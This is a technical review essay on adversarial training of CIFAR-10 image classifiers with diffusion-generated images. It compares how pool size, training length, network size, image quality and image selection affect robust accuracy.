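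Wang and colleagues say only that they stopped selecting images for pools above one million, so the smaller pools presumably contain selected images. If so, the 1.29-point gain from 500,000 to five million images reflects both the larger number of images and the end of selection. The gains before and after it, of 7.05 and 0.48 points, don't have this problem, because both pools were selected in the first comparison and neither was in the second.

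Drawing one million images at random from the unselected five million would have made the comparison fair. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) does this with the same EDM images to compare one, five and ten million without bias from the classifier. However, it reports certified robustness, where a mathematical proof rather than an attack shows that no permitted change can alter the prediction. Its accuracies therefore can't replace the missing AutoAttack result.

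Wang and colleagues gained 0.20 points, reaching 64.25 percent, when they raised the share of generated images from 0.7 to 0.8 with a pool of five million. Quadrupling the pool to 20 million gained them about as much, although both differences are close to the noise. They had found 0.7 to be the best share for one million images, so using it for every pool may slightly understate the results possible with larger pools.

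A bigger discrepancy appears in their test of batch sizes, which also used five million images. According to the text, these networks trained for 400 epochs, and the one with a batch size of 512 reached 65.21 percent. In the pool-size series, what looks like the same setting reached 64.05 percent. The difference of 1.16 points is more than twice the gain from increasing the pool from five to 50 million images, and the change in generated share could explain only a small part of it. Wang and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy.

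The batch-size runs may have been longer than stated. They gave 65.29 percent at a batch size of 1,024, and another table in the paper lists 65.40 percent for 800 epochs with the same batch size and five million images. The result therefore fits a run of 800 epochs much better than one of 400, but this is only a guess from the numbers. The comparison between pool sizes is still valid as long as all ten networks in the series were trained with the same recipe. However, the discrepancy casts doubt on the figure of 64 percent for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with five million images.

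## Longer training moves the point of saturation

All ten networks in the pool-size series trained for 400 epochs, too few to use most of a 50-million-image pool. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed the pool at 20 million EDM images and varied the number of epochs. They trained six WRN-28-10 networks, each from scratch, with a batch size of 2,048 and a generated share of 0.8. At that share, each epoch makes 40,000 draws from the pool, and the table's counts of draws and distinct images are calculated from this rate. The accuracies are percentages for the version of each network that did best on the held-out training images.

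| Epochs | Draws | Distinct images seen | Best epoch | Clean accuracy | PGD-40 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 million | 11.0 million | 370 | 91.27 | 64.65 | 63.69 |
| 800 | 32 million | 16.0 million | 755 | 92.08 | 66.61 | 65.66 |
| 1,200 | 48 million | 18.2 million | 1,154 | 92.43 | 67.45 | 66.31 |
| 1,600 | 64 million | 19.2 million | 1,593 | 92.51 | 68.05 | 67.14 |
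| 2,000 | 80 million | 19.6 million | 1,978 | 92.41 | 68.32 | 67.22 |
| 2,400 | 96 million | 19.8 million | 2,358 | 92.58 | 68.43 | 67.31 |

Training six times as long adds 3.62 points of robust accuracy, while enlarging the image pool a hundredfold, from 500,000 to 50 million, adds only 1.77. Longer training also raises clean accuracy by 1.3 points, whereas enlarging the pool beyond one million images leaves it unchanged.

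The returns from longer training also diminish. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 epochs adds 1.97 points and doubling it again adds 1.48, but the last 800 epochs add only 0.17. The AutoAttack gains are a little uneven, while the PGD-40 gains shrink at every step, from 1.96 points to 0.84, 0.60, 0.27 and 0.11. Wang and colleagues recommend training for as long as possible when there are enough images. At their reported speed, the last 800 epochs take about 46 hours on four A100 GPUs.

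By 1,600 epochs the network has trained on 96 percent of the pool, and the next 32 million draws add fewer than 0.7 million new images. The curve flattens just as the new images run out. On this evidence alone, a larger pool might keep the curve rising.

### Without generated images, more epochs do harm

Wang and colleagues also trained two networks on the original photographs alone, one for 400 epochs and the other for 800. The best versions came at epochs 86 and 88, respectively, after which robust accuracy fell from 54.57 to 44.89 percent in the shorter run and from 53.13 to 44.58 percent in the longer one.

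Doubling the planned length of training did not delay the peak but lowered it by 1.44 points. This drop is larger than expected by chance, given the spread of ±0.39 that Gowal and colleagues found among networks trained without generated images. The learning rate may be responsible. It starts at 0.2 and falls along a cosine curve over the whole planned run, so it has hardly dropped by epoch 88 of 800. Overfitting then begins before the network can benefit from a lower learning rate.

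Each of these networks peaked after using each photograph fewer than 90 times. The 2,400-epoch run with generated images used each photograph about 480 times, yet its final version was within 0.01 points of its best.

### One to 50 million images at different training lengths

In four of their tables, Wang and colleagues report much of the data needed to compare pool sizes at different training lengths, but they don't make the comparison themselves. The next table gives robust accuracy in percent for WRN-28-10, with the average number of draws per generated image in brackets.

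| Pool size | 400 epochs, batch 512 | 800 epochs, batch 1,024 | 1,600 epochs, batch 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63.35 (14) | 63.96 (28) | – |
| 5 million | 64.05 (2.8) | 65.40 (5.6) | 66.34 (12.8) |
| 20 million | 64.27 (0.7) | – | 67.14 (3.2) |
| 50 million | 64.53 (0.28) | – | 67.17 (1.3) |

The share of generated images is 0.7 in the first two columns and 0.8 in the last, assuming the 50-million run followed the paper's rule for large pools.

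Going from five to 20 million images adds 0.22 points at 400 epochs, which is within the noise, and 0.80 points at 1,600 epochs. The gap between one and five million images also grows with longer training, from 0.70 points at 400 epochs to 1.44 at 800. The selection of images for the one-million pool affects the results at both training lengths, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap doubled.

Each cell in the table reports a single run, except the one-million-image result at 400 epochs, where five runs varied by ±0.12 points. If the other results vary as much, the change in a gap from one training length to another has a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The two gaps widened by 0.58 and 0.74 points, so chance is unlikely to explain both increases.

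The gain from a larger pool is largely related to how many times training draws each image. A larger pool adds at most half a point when training draws each image about three times or less, but the next larger pool adds 0.7 to 1.4 points when training draws each image 13 times or more. As a rough rule, a pool is large enough if training uses each image only a few times, so a run with four times as many draws needs a pool about four times as large. Nine results are too few to establish this rule, but they explain why five million images were nearly enough for 400 epochs and clearly too few for 1,600.

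### Repeated images are still useful

Longer training helps even when it brings in almost no new images. With five million images and a generated share of 0.8, robust accuracy rises from 64.25 percent at 400 epochs to 65.53 at 800 and 66.34 at 1,600. Accuracy is slightly lower at each length with a share of 0.7. The 400-epoch run already uses 4.8 million of the five million images, so nearly all the additional draws in the longer runs are repeats.

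Each time an image is repeated, the training program shifts it by a few pixels and flips it at random, then computes a new attack against the current network. A run can therefore gain from repeated images as well as new ones, although the number of distinct images seen accounted well for the flattening at 400 epochs. With 20 million images, going from 400 to 1,600 epochs adds 2.9 points. Judging by the smaller pool, about 2.2 of these points come from longer training alone, and the other 0.6 or so come from the larger supply of images.

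Starting from five million images and 400 epochs, training longer is a better use of computation than generating more images. Another 1,200 epochs take about 69 hours on four A100s and add about two points. Generating another 45 million images takes about 98 hours on the same GPUs and adds half a point if training stays at 400 epochs.

The gain from longer training may not come entirely from the extra draws, because batch size doubles each time training length does. Every run in the comparison makes about 39,000 weight updates, but the longer runs compute each update from more images. The gains therefore can't come from a larger number of updates, though some might come from less noisy updates.

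The six runs with 20 million images have the opposite problem, because their batch size stays at 2,048 and the number of updates therefore grows with the number of epochs. The 400-epoch run makes only about 9,800 updates and reaches 63.69 percent, compared with 64.27 percent for the network trained on 20 million images with a batch size of 512. The extra updates probably explain some of the steep rise from 400 to 800 epochs. Running 1,600 epochs at a batch size of 512 would help separate the effect of more epochs from that of more updates, but Wang and colleagues report no such run.

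### Why 50 million images add so little to 20 million

At 1,600 epochs, increasing the pool from 20 to 50 million images improves robustness by only 0.03 points, even though the network trains on nearly twice as many distinct images. In 64 million draws, the smaller pool supplies 19.2 million distinct images and the larger one 36.1 million. The small gain therefore can't be explained by a failure to draw the additional images, although that could explain the small gain from the largest pool at 400 epochs.

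Going from five to 20 million images added 0.80 points with 3.8 times as many distinct images. At the same rate, going to 50 million should have added almost 0.4 points. If single runs vary by ±0.12, a shortfall of that size is only about one and a half standard deviations, so noise could have hidden a real gain of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

But long runs may vary less. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports three runs of a modified recipe with the same network, 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, and their results varied by only ±0.03. If results from the original recipe vary as little, the second flattening is real.

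Longer training doesn't help much at this stage either, since going from 1,600 to 2,400 epochs with 20 million images added only 0.17 points. Wang and colleagues did not increase the number of images and epochs together on this network. A run with 50 million images and 2,400 epochs would use about 43 million distinct images and would show whether the larger pool helps again when training is longer.

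Network size may also limit the gains. Bartoldson and colleagues found that networks with fewer than 100 million parameters underfit when trained on more than ten million good-quality images: their losses were higher than predicted from other runs. WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters, but their clearest example has only six million, so the finding is suggestive but not conclusive for WRN-28-10. It still lends more support at 1,600 epochs to the explanation Wang and colleagues proposed for the 400-epoch results, that the network's capacity is limited, because unseen images can no longer explain the saturation.

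Image quality is another candidate, but comparing pool sizes can't test it, because the same EDM model produced all three pools.

The training method could also be the cause, though the batch size and learning rate were probably not poorly chosen. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 2,048 and a learning rate of 0.2, and their 1,600-epoch runs processed 80 million images, counting the original photographs. A search by Bartoldson and colleagues favoured the same values for runs that process between 10 million and 200 million images.

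Changes to the loss function do make a difference. With the same network, 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* lists two improvements on the 67.31 percent that Wang and colleagues reached:

- A modified Kullback–Leibler loss called IKL gives 67.75 percent, at the cost of 0.3 points of clean accuracy.
- Diffusion representation alignment (DRA) gives 67.86 percent and raises clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

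DRA adds a loss term that encourages the classifier's internal features for an attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's features for the image with a little noise added. A small extra network maps the classifier's features to those of the diffusion model, and the added term measures how well the two agree. The diffusion model is the EDM model that generated the training images, and its weights stay fixed. Training on CIFAR-10 is only about 4 percent slower with DRA.

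Either change improves accuracy more than 30 million extra images or 800 extra epochs did. So a WRN-28-10 could exceed 67.3 percent with that pool, although half a point is a modest improvement. DRA doesn't isolate the effect of a better training method, because it gives the classifier information from inside the generator that the images alone may not convey.

### Later evidence on pool size and training length

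No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a full grid of pool sizes and epoch counts. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) come closest in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, though with much smaller pools. They also trained WRN-28-10 networks and counted 50,000 images as an epoch. Robust accuracy peaked at about epoch 75 without extra data, about epoch 100 with 50,000 extra real images, and about epoch 185 with 500,000. A pool of one million DDPM images needed 400 epochs.

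Their AutoAttack results allow a small comparison of two pool sizes at two training lengths. With a random 200,000 of the DDPM images, the network's accuracy peaked near epoch 100, at 54.2 percent. With all one million, it was 55.9 percent at epoch 100 and later rose to 58.4 percent. The larger pool's lead grew from 1.7 points at epoch 100 to 4.2 points once both networks had reached their best. Because these accuracies are lower than others have reported for the same network and kind of image, the gaps between the two pools are more informative than the accuracies themselves.

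The result at epoch 100 depends heavily on the learning rate schedule. The 55.9 percent comes from a schedule that lowers the rate in steps. When Ghosh and colleagues used a cosine schedule and stopped at the same epoch, the network trained on all one million images reached only 48.6 percent, probably because the rate was still high. A reader relying on the 48.6 percent figure would conclude that the larger pool made the network less robust.

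*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports two results for a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer reached 66.41 percent with 20 million images and 500 epochs, and 71.31 percent with 50 million images and 2,000 epochs. Because both the number of images and the training length increased, these results don't show how much of the 4.9-point gain came from the additional images.

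## Larger networks and the 70.69 percent record

The WRN-28-10 levelled off near 67.3 percent robust accuracy, which Wang and colleagues attributed to its limited capacity. If they are right, a larger network should gain more from the same extra images. They also trained three WRN-70-16 networks, which have about seven times as many parameters, and one of these set the 2023 record of 70.69 percent. The table pairs each larger network with the most similar WRN-28-10 run, with robust accuracy in percent and the lead in percentage points.

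| Generated images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Lead of WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63.35 (400 epochs, batch 512) | 65.54 (400 epochs, batch 512) | 2.19 |
| 5 million | 65.53 (800 epochs, batch 1,024) | 67.92 (800 epochs, batch 512) | 2.39 |
| 50 million | 67.17 (1,600 epochs, batch 2,048) | 70.69 (2,000 epochs, batch 1,024) | 3.52 |

The best WRN-28-10 run, with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, reached 67.31 percent, 3.38 points below the record. The larger network's lead therefore grows by at least 1.2 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this growth if WRN-70-16 runs vary as little as WRN-28-10 runs. The lead in clean accuracy grows only from 0.86 points with one million images to 0.98 with 50 million.

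### Pool size, epochs and batch size rise together

The two networks were trained the same way only in the one-million-image row. With 50 million images, the WRN-70-16 trained for 25 percent more epochs at half the batch size, so it received about 98,000 weight updates, compared with 39,000 for the WRN-28-10. The extra epochs probably account for little of the lead, because a WRN-28-10 with 20 million images gained only 0.08 points between 1,600 and 2,000 epochs. The effect of the smaller batches is harder to judge. They allow more updates, but on a WRN-28-10 with five million images, Wang and colleagues got slightly better results from a batch size of 2,048 than from 1,024.

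Even if the larger network does gain more, these runs don't show whether it benefits more from new images or from longer training, because both increase together. Between the smallest and largest WRN-70-16 runs, the number of draws rises from 14 million to 80 million, and the number of distinct images seen rises from one million to about 40 million. Generating more images for large networks would be worthwhile only if the extra gain comes from the new images.

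Telling these apart requires several WRN-70-16 runs of the same length with different pool sizes, and no one appears to have published such a series. One likely reason is the amount of computation required. An epoch takes 9.93 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, so the record run took about 14 days, or 2,650 GPU-hours. Repeating the ten-pool series with this network, at 400 epochs per run, would take about twice as many GPU-hours.

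### The lead does not always grow

Similar pairs of runs exist for the DDPM images of 2021 and for two other tests. One test uses CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The other uses CIFAR-10 but limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 128/255, instead of limiting the change to each colour value separately. The table gives WRN-70-16's lead over WRN-28-10 in points.

| Test | Generator | Lead with 1 million images | Lead with the largest pool |
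|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | DDPM | 2.85 | 2.72 (100 million) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDM | 2.19 | 3.52 (50 million) |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean limit | EDM | 1.18 | 1.23 (50 million) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | EDM | 3.04 | 3.84 (50 million) |

The DDPM comparison is the cleanest, because Gowal and colleagues trained both networks for the same number of epochs at each pool size. The WRN-70-16 led by 2.70 points without generated images, and by almost the same margin with one million and 100 million. So on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lead grew only with the better EDM images. Perhaps flaws in the DDPM images held both networks back equally, leaving the larger one little more to learn from a larger pool. But better images can't be enough to widen the lead, because it hardly grew under the Euclidean limit, where Wang and colleagues also used EDM images and the same training lengths and batch sizes.

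The larger network's lead at one million images is uncertain. In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues trained both networks on one million EDM images, also for 400 epochs at a batch size of 512. The WRN-28-10 reached 61.66 percent and the WRN-70-16 reached 65.02, a lead of 3.36 points, which is about as large as the one Wang and colleagues found with 50 million images. The activation function, which each layer applies to its outputs, may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues used a smooth one called SiLU, while Peng and colleagues name the older ReLU as their default.

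The 2.19-point lead is the better starting point for judging growth, because the same team trained the networks it is compared with. But small changes to the training recipe can shift the lead considerably. With one million DDPM images, Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The WRN-28-10 stayed at 60.73 percent while the WRN-70-16 rose from 63.58 to 64.20, so the lead grew by 0.62 points with no additional generated images.

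### When capacity matters

Researchers can't control how well generated images cover the distribution of real photographs. Gowal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that used images from BigGAN, the older generator, in place of real ones. They trained each network on a mix of BigGAN images and the coloured blurs they had sampled from Gaussians, then tested it on 10,000 BigGAN images it had not seen.

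They kept the share of blurs at 99 percent. The other 1 percent consisted of BigGAN images, and they increased the number of classes these came from one at a time, from zero to ten. As they added classes, robust accuracy rose more for large networks than for small ones. With all ten classes, the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy was 17.37 points higher than that of the much smaller ResNet-18.

In a companion experiment, the blurs were gradually replaced with BigGAN images. Once the training images came from the same distribution as the test images, all the networks could get close to zero error under attack, and network size mattered much less.

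A likely explanation is that fitting the blurs, which are 99 of every 100 training images, uses up most of a small network's capacity. A large network can fit them and still learn from the few useful images. Gowal and colleagues conclude that capacity can make up for a poor generator, as long as the generated images cover the whole real distribution.

This does not show that a larger pool helps a large network more, because the experiment added classes, not images per class. It also seems to imply the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result, where the lead grew with the better images but not with the poorer ones. The difficulty of the task may explain the conflict. BigGAN images are easy to classify under attack, so even a small network can do well once it trains on the right distribution. On CIFAR-10, the record network still failed on 29 percent of attacked test images. A WRN-28-10 might lack the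 capacity for that task even with perfect training images, and better images would then widen the larger network's lead.

There is other evidence that larger networks make more use of generated images:

- On ImageNet, the five million DDPM images that added 0.9 points to Gowal and colleagues' large ResNet-152 in 200 epochs added only 0.18 to the smaller ResNet-50.
- Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks, using four sizes of WideResNet, with and without one million DDPM images. Network size mattered more with the generated images, while the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging mattered less.
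- *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the gains from more data eventually diminish for 1-Lipschitz networks unless the network also grows. (The output of such a network can't change by more than its input does, which makes it possible to prove robustness.)

The ImageNet and WideResNet experiments compare one pool of generated images with none, so they can't show whether network size matters more as the pool grows from one million to 50 million images. The 1-Lipschitz experiments did increase the amount of data and used more computation for larger sets, so too little training is a less likely cause of the flattening. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* suggests that the lower quality of generated images may be partly responsible.

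### Depth, width and design

The WRN-70-16 has 2.75 times as many blocks of layers as the WRN-28-10, and each layer has 1.6 times as many channels. The added width alone multiplies the parameters by about 2.6, so depth and width contribute about equally to the network's larger size. Comparing these two networks can't show whether the added depth or the added width improves robustness.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained WideResNets with every combination of four depths, from 28 to 46 layers, and three width multipliers, 10, 15 and 20. They trained each of the twelve networks once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images, which were real photographs rather than generated ones.

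Doubling the width from 10 to 20 raised robust accuracy by an average of 1.3 points across the four depths without the extra photographs, and by 1.8 points with them. Increasing the depth from 28 to 46 layers added an average of 1.2 points across the three widths without the photographs, and 1.0 with them. Repeated runs of the smallest network varied by about ±0.25 points, so the larger gain from width with the photographs is only weak evidence that extra data makes width more valuable. The largest network's lead over the smallest was similar in both settings, at 2.44 points without the photographs and 2.73 with them.

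For about the same training time, a deeper network did better than a wider one. A WRN-46-15 took about as long to train as a WRN-28-20 but scored 0.96 points higher without the extra photographs and 0.66 points higher with them.

Peng and colleagues took this idea further. A WideResNet processes an image in several stages, each consisting of a number of blocks. For a network with n stages, they defined

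$$\text{width-depth ratio}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

where W is the number of channels in a stage and D the number of blocks. The formula leaves out the last stage, because earlier work had found that making it smaller improves robustness. They trained randomly chosen networks on ImageNet and found the most robust ones at ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. By this formula, the standard WRN-70-16 has a ratio of about 35. Their version has a ratio of 10.6, with almost three times as many blocks in the first two stages and about a sixth fewer channels, but still has 267 million parameters.

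The next table compares standard and redesigned networks trained with EDM images on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is in percent.

| Parameters | Generated images | Standard | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | 1 million | 61.66 | 65.11 | 3.45 |
| 67 million | 1 million | 62.83 | 65.71 | 2.88 |
| 267 million | 1 million | 65.02 | 66.33 | 1.31 |
| 267 million | 50 million | 70.69 | 71.07 | 0.38 |

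With one million images, the redesigned network with 37 million parameters does as well as the standard one with 267 million. The redesign also cuts the largest network's lead over the smallest from 3.36 to 1.22 points. A better design at the same size can therefore provide much of the gain that standard networks seem to get from being larger.

Peng and colleagues also modified the first layers, replaced ReLU with SiLU and added squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which rescale each channel according to the content of the image, so this is not a clean test of depth against width. When they applied the changes one by one to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the new depths and widths accounted for 3.28 of the total gain of 9.06 points under a ten-step PGD attack, and SiLU for 3.22. They give no such breakdown for CIFAR-10.

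With 50 million images, they used the same training method as Wang and colleagues and raised the record from that group's 70.69 percent to 71.07 percent. This gain of 0.38 points is not directly comparable to the 1.31 points at one million images because the baselines differ. Wang and colleagues' network already used SiLU, and measured against their 65.54 percent for one million images, the redesign gains only 0.79 points. The drop from 0.79 to 0.38 is small enough that chance could explain it.

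### Why 70.69 percent looked like a plateau

The run by Wang and colleagues was the first to exceed 70 percent on CIFAR-10 without outside photographs. It beat the previous best result without such photographs by 4.58 points and the best result with them by 4.11. A few months later, a thorough redesign of the network added only 0.38 points, so progress appeared to have stalled at about 70 or 71 percent.

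But the two results are close partly because both runs used 267 million parameters, 50 million EDM images and the same training method. The original run combined the larger of the two standard networks on RobustBench with the largest pool of generated images and the longest WRN-70-16 training that Wang and colleagues reported. It was at the practical limit of the time, and there was no larger run to show whether the curve was flattening.

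The pool was probably large enough for that run, since training used each image only 1.6 times on average. When images were reused this little, larger pools had improved a WRN-28-10 by at most half a point. Longer training might have helped, but Wang and colleagues did not train this network beyond 2,000 epochs. According to a later analysis by Bartoldson and colleagues, a smaller network could also have made better use of the same computation.

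In late 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues asked how much further computing power alone could raise robust accuracy. For the best of their 320 networks at each level of computation, they fitted

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{\alpha}$$

and found α = 0.01. With such a small exponent, ten times the computation raises an accuracy of 60 percent by only about 1.4 points. Their best network reached 60.14 percent. On this curve, getting from there to 70.69 percent would take at least tens of thousands of times as much computation, even allowing for the rounding of α.

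Wang and colleagues had already reached 70.69 percent with the same WRN-70-16 and only five times as many epochs as the longest runs behind the fit. The curve was based on networks trained with one million DDPM images or none, so it could not account for the gains from better images and a larger pool. It probably also started too low, because Debenedetti and colleagues got only 59.92 percent when they tried to reproduce the 63.58 percent that Gowal and colleagues had reported for a WRN-70-16 with one million images. They could not explain the 3.66-point shortfall, which is larger than the WRN-70-16's lead over the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at any pool size.

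## Better or better-chosen images against more images

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 to 63.35 percent robust accuracy in 400 epochs with one million EDM images. Gowal and colleagues reached 63.38 percent with the same architecture in 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images. At face value, Wang and colleagues achieved nearly the same robust accuracy with a hundredth as many images by using better ones. They also trained for a fifth as many epochs and raised clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

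The real ratio is smaller than 100 to 1. Wang and colleagues selected their million images from five million, so they generated a twentieth as many as Gowal and colleagues, whose run probably used only about half of its 100 million. The two sets also differ in selection and labelling, as well as in the quality of the generator.

The ratio also depends on the accuracy at which one compares the generators. One million DDPM images gave 60.73 percent. The EDM series reaches that accuracy between 200,000 images (59.91 percent) and 500,000 (62.76 percent), at about 260,000 if accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of pool size. One EDM image is then equivalent to about four DDPM images. The ratio is much larger at 63 percent because the DDPM curve is so flat there that a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a very large difference in the number of images.

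After 2,000 epochs of training in both cases, 20 million unfiltered EDM images give 67.22 percent accuracy, 3.84 points more than 100 million DDPM images. With one million images from each generator, EDM's lead was 2.62 points. If accuracy with DDPM images levels off below 67 percent, adding more of them would not close the gap.

Part of the lead may come from the training recipe. Wang and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in each label, and found that it added 0.52 points with a million EDM images. Gowal and colleagues do not list it among their settings.

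### One million images at different levels of quality

To test image quality on its own, Wang and colleagues kept the pool at one million EDM images and varied the number of sampling steps the diffusion model takes to turn noise into a picture. They tested both class-conditional EDM, which generates images of a requested class, and unconditional EDM, which does not. Robust accuracy is in percent, for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs.

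| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78 | 37.78 | 57.19 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81 | 2.64 | 61.92 |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24 | 2.00 | 62.31 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35 | 1.96 | 62.45 |
| 25 | 1.84 | 63.31 | 1.98 | 62.40 |
| 30 | 1.86 | 63.25 | 1.99 | 62.33 |
| 35 | 1.87 | 63.13 | 2.00 | 62.37 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03 | 2.01 | 62.24 |

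With class-conditional images, going from 5 to 10 steps adds 5.03 points, and the next ten steps add 0.54. Beyond 20 steps, both FID and robust accuracy get slightly worse. The differences between 15 and 40 steps are close to the noise, but the order by robust accuracy is almost the same as the order by FID in both series, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even the five-step images are much better than none, since the same network reaches only 54.37 percent without generated images. (The five-step accuracies may be slightly wrong. Both are higher than the accuracies under PGD-40, which is normally the weaker attack.)

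Using generation time to make better images seems to help more than using it to make more of them. Generating five million images takes 5.4 hours with 10 steps and 10.9 hours with 20, so ten million 10-step images take about as long as five million 20-step images. Doubling the pool from five to ten million added only 0.14 points at 400 epochs, while the extra ten steps added 0.54, though with a pool of one million.

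Class conditioning helps more than the change in FID would suggest. For images made in 20 steps, it adds 0.90 points of robust accuracy, although FID falls only from 1.96 to 1.82. Class-conditional images made in 10 steps have a worse FID of 2.48, yet they give 0.36 points more robust accuracy than the best unconditional set. The gain could come from more accurate labels, because a classifier with 96.15 percent test accuracy labelled the unconditional images. But Carmon and colleagues gained less than half a point on house numbers by replacing machine-made labels with true ones, so labels may not explain the whole difference.

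Wang and colleagues also tested an older diffusion model with a better sampling procedure, leaving its weights unchanged. FID fell from 10.06 to 2.98 in about the same generation time, and robust accuracy rose from 60.53 to 61.46 percent. Some of the weakness of generated images therefore comes from the sampling procedure.

### Where FID gives the wrong order

FID is less reliable for comparing different generators. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with one million images from each of five sources. These included VDVAE (a variational autoencoder) and StyleGAN2 (from the same family of generators as BigGAN). The table also gives two measures they proposed to supplement FID. All columns except FID are in percent.

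| Source of images | FID | Nearest neighbour in training / test / generated set | Coverage of test set | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blurs | 117.62 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 99.7 | 12.2 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 12.0 / 12.1 / 75.9 | 33.8 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 15.0 / 14.8 / 70.2 | 39.1 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.1 / 27.2 / 44.7 | 48.3 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.3 / 29.2 / 41.5 | 49.1 | 60.73 |

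StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but training on its images gives 2.56 points less robust accuracy. Filtering can't explain the difference, because Gowal and colleagues filtered neither set. StyleGAN2 images raised clean accuracy by up to 3.45 points and DDPM images by up to 2.05, so the images that most improve clean accuracy aren't always the best for robust accuracy.

A generator could get an almost perfect FID score by copying the training photographs, which would add nothing to training. The measure of complementarity is meant to detect this. Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images each from the generator, the training set and the test set, and described every image by 100 numbers derived from the features that FID uses. For each generated image, they found the nearest of all the other images and noted which set it came from. With an ideal generator, the nearest image would come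 from each set a third of the time. With a generator that copies, it would always come from the training set. If the generated images resembled each other more than they resembled photographs, it would often come from the generated set.

Each generated image is matched to its closest test image, and coverage is the share of test images matched at least once. Several generated images often share the same closest test image, so coverage stays well below 100 percent even for a perfect generator. Real training photographs cover 52.3 percent of the test set, and DDPM images come close to that.

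Both measures rank the five sources in the same order as robust accuracy. But DDPM's lead over StyleGAN2 in coverage is only 0.8 points, which seems too little to explain a 2.56-point gap in robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues also suggest that StyleGAN2 memorised some training images, because its images are closest to a training image slightly more often than to a test image. The difference they found was 0.9 points, which could be chance, since the standard error with 10,000 images is about 0.7 points. When they repeated the measurement with features from another network, DDPM itself leaned further towards the training set, at 31.2 percent against 26.4. They advise caution because distance between features measures similarity inaccurately. Wang and colleagues report only FID for EDM, so it is unclear whether better coverage contributes to its advantage.

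### Keeping the images a classifier is sure of

The classifier-based filter used to build the one-million-image EDM set removes images whose class is unclear. It probably also removes unusual views and images that lie between two classes, though these images might be useful for robust training.

Wang and colleagues did not compare the filtered million images with a random million, so the benefit of the filter is unknown. However, keeping all five million images seems better than filtering them. Training on all of them beat training on the filtered million by 0.70 points at 400 epochs and 1.44 at 800. Filtering saves little except disk space, because all five million images must be generated first and training takes as long on either set.

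*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* draws its million generated images at random, without the filter. It measures certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no permitted change to the image alters the prediction. The proof relies on a built-in bound on how much the network's outputs can change. If the top class's score exceeds the second-highest by more than any permitted change could make up, the prediction must stay the same.

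The next table shows certified accuracy in percent for the longest run of each network type, using the largest version where there were several. The first two networks are certified against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the usual limit, and the last two against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255.

| Network | Epochs | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
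|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1,600 | 34.00 | 37.53 | 37.20 | 37.03 |
| SortNet without dropout | 6,000 | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.52 | 41.78 |
| LOT | 600 | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
| GloroNet | 2,400 | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |

The gains level off here too, and much earlier. Across the paper's 21 combinations of network size and training length for LOT and GloroNet, the first million images add an average of 2.8 points and the next nine million add 0.1. The small decline for ℓ∞-dist Net is probably noise, since the same paper says that a different random seed can change certified accuracy by half a point or more.

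A likely reason is that these networks are too constrained to memorise a million images. With one million, the gap between training and test accuracy has almost disappeared, and according to the paper, further images should make no difference. Adversarially trained WideResNets are less constrained, so they can still gain from larger pools. Too few draws can't be the cause for SortNet, because at a generated share of 0.7 its run makes 210 million, enough to use each of ten million images 21 times.

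### Choosing images near the decision boundary

Ghosh and colleagues prefer images close to the boundary between two classes, almost the opposite of those a confidence filter keeps. They argue that a network learns more from these images because images far from the boundary are already hard to attack.

To find images near a boundary with little computation, the method passes every generated image through an ordinary classifier and takes the features from its second-to-last layer. It then groups the features with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that the points lie as close as possible to their nearest centres. If d₁ is the distance from an image's features to the nearest centre and d₂ the distance to the second nearest, a small d₂ − d₁ means the image is between two groups and probably near a boundary. For a selection of 200,000 images, the best mix was 40 percent boundary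 images and 60 percent random ones. Too many boundary images led to overfitting.

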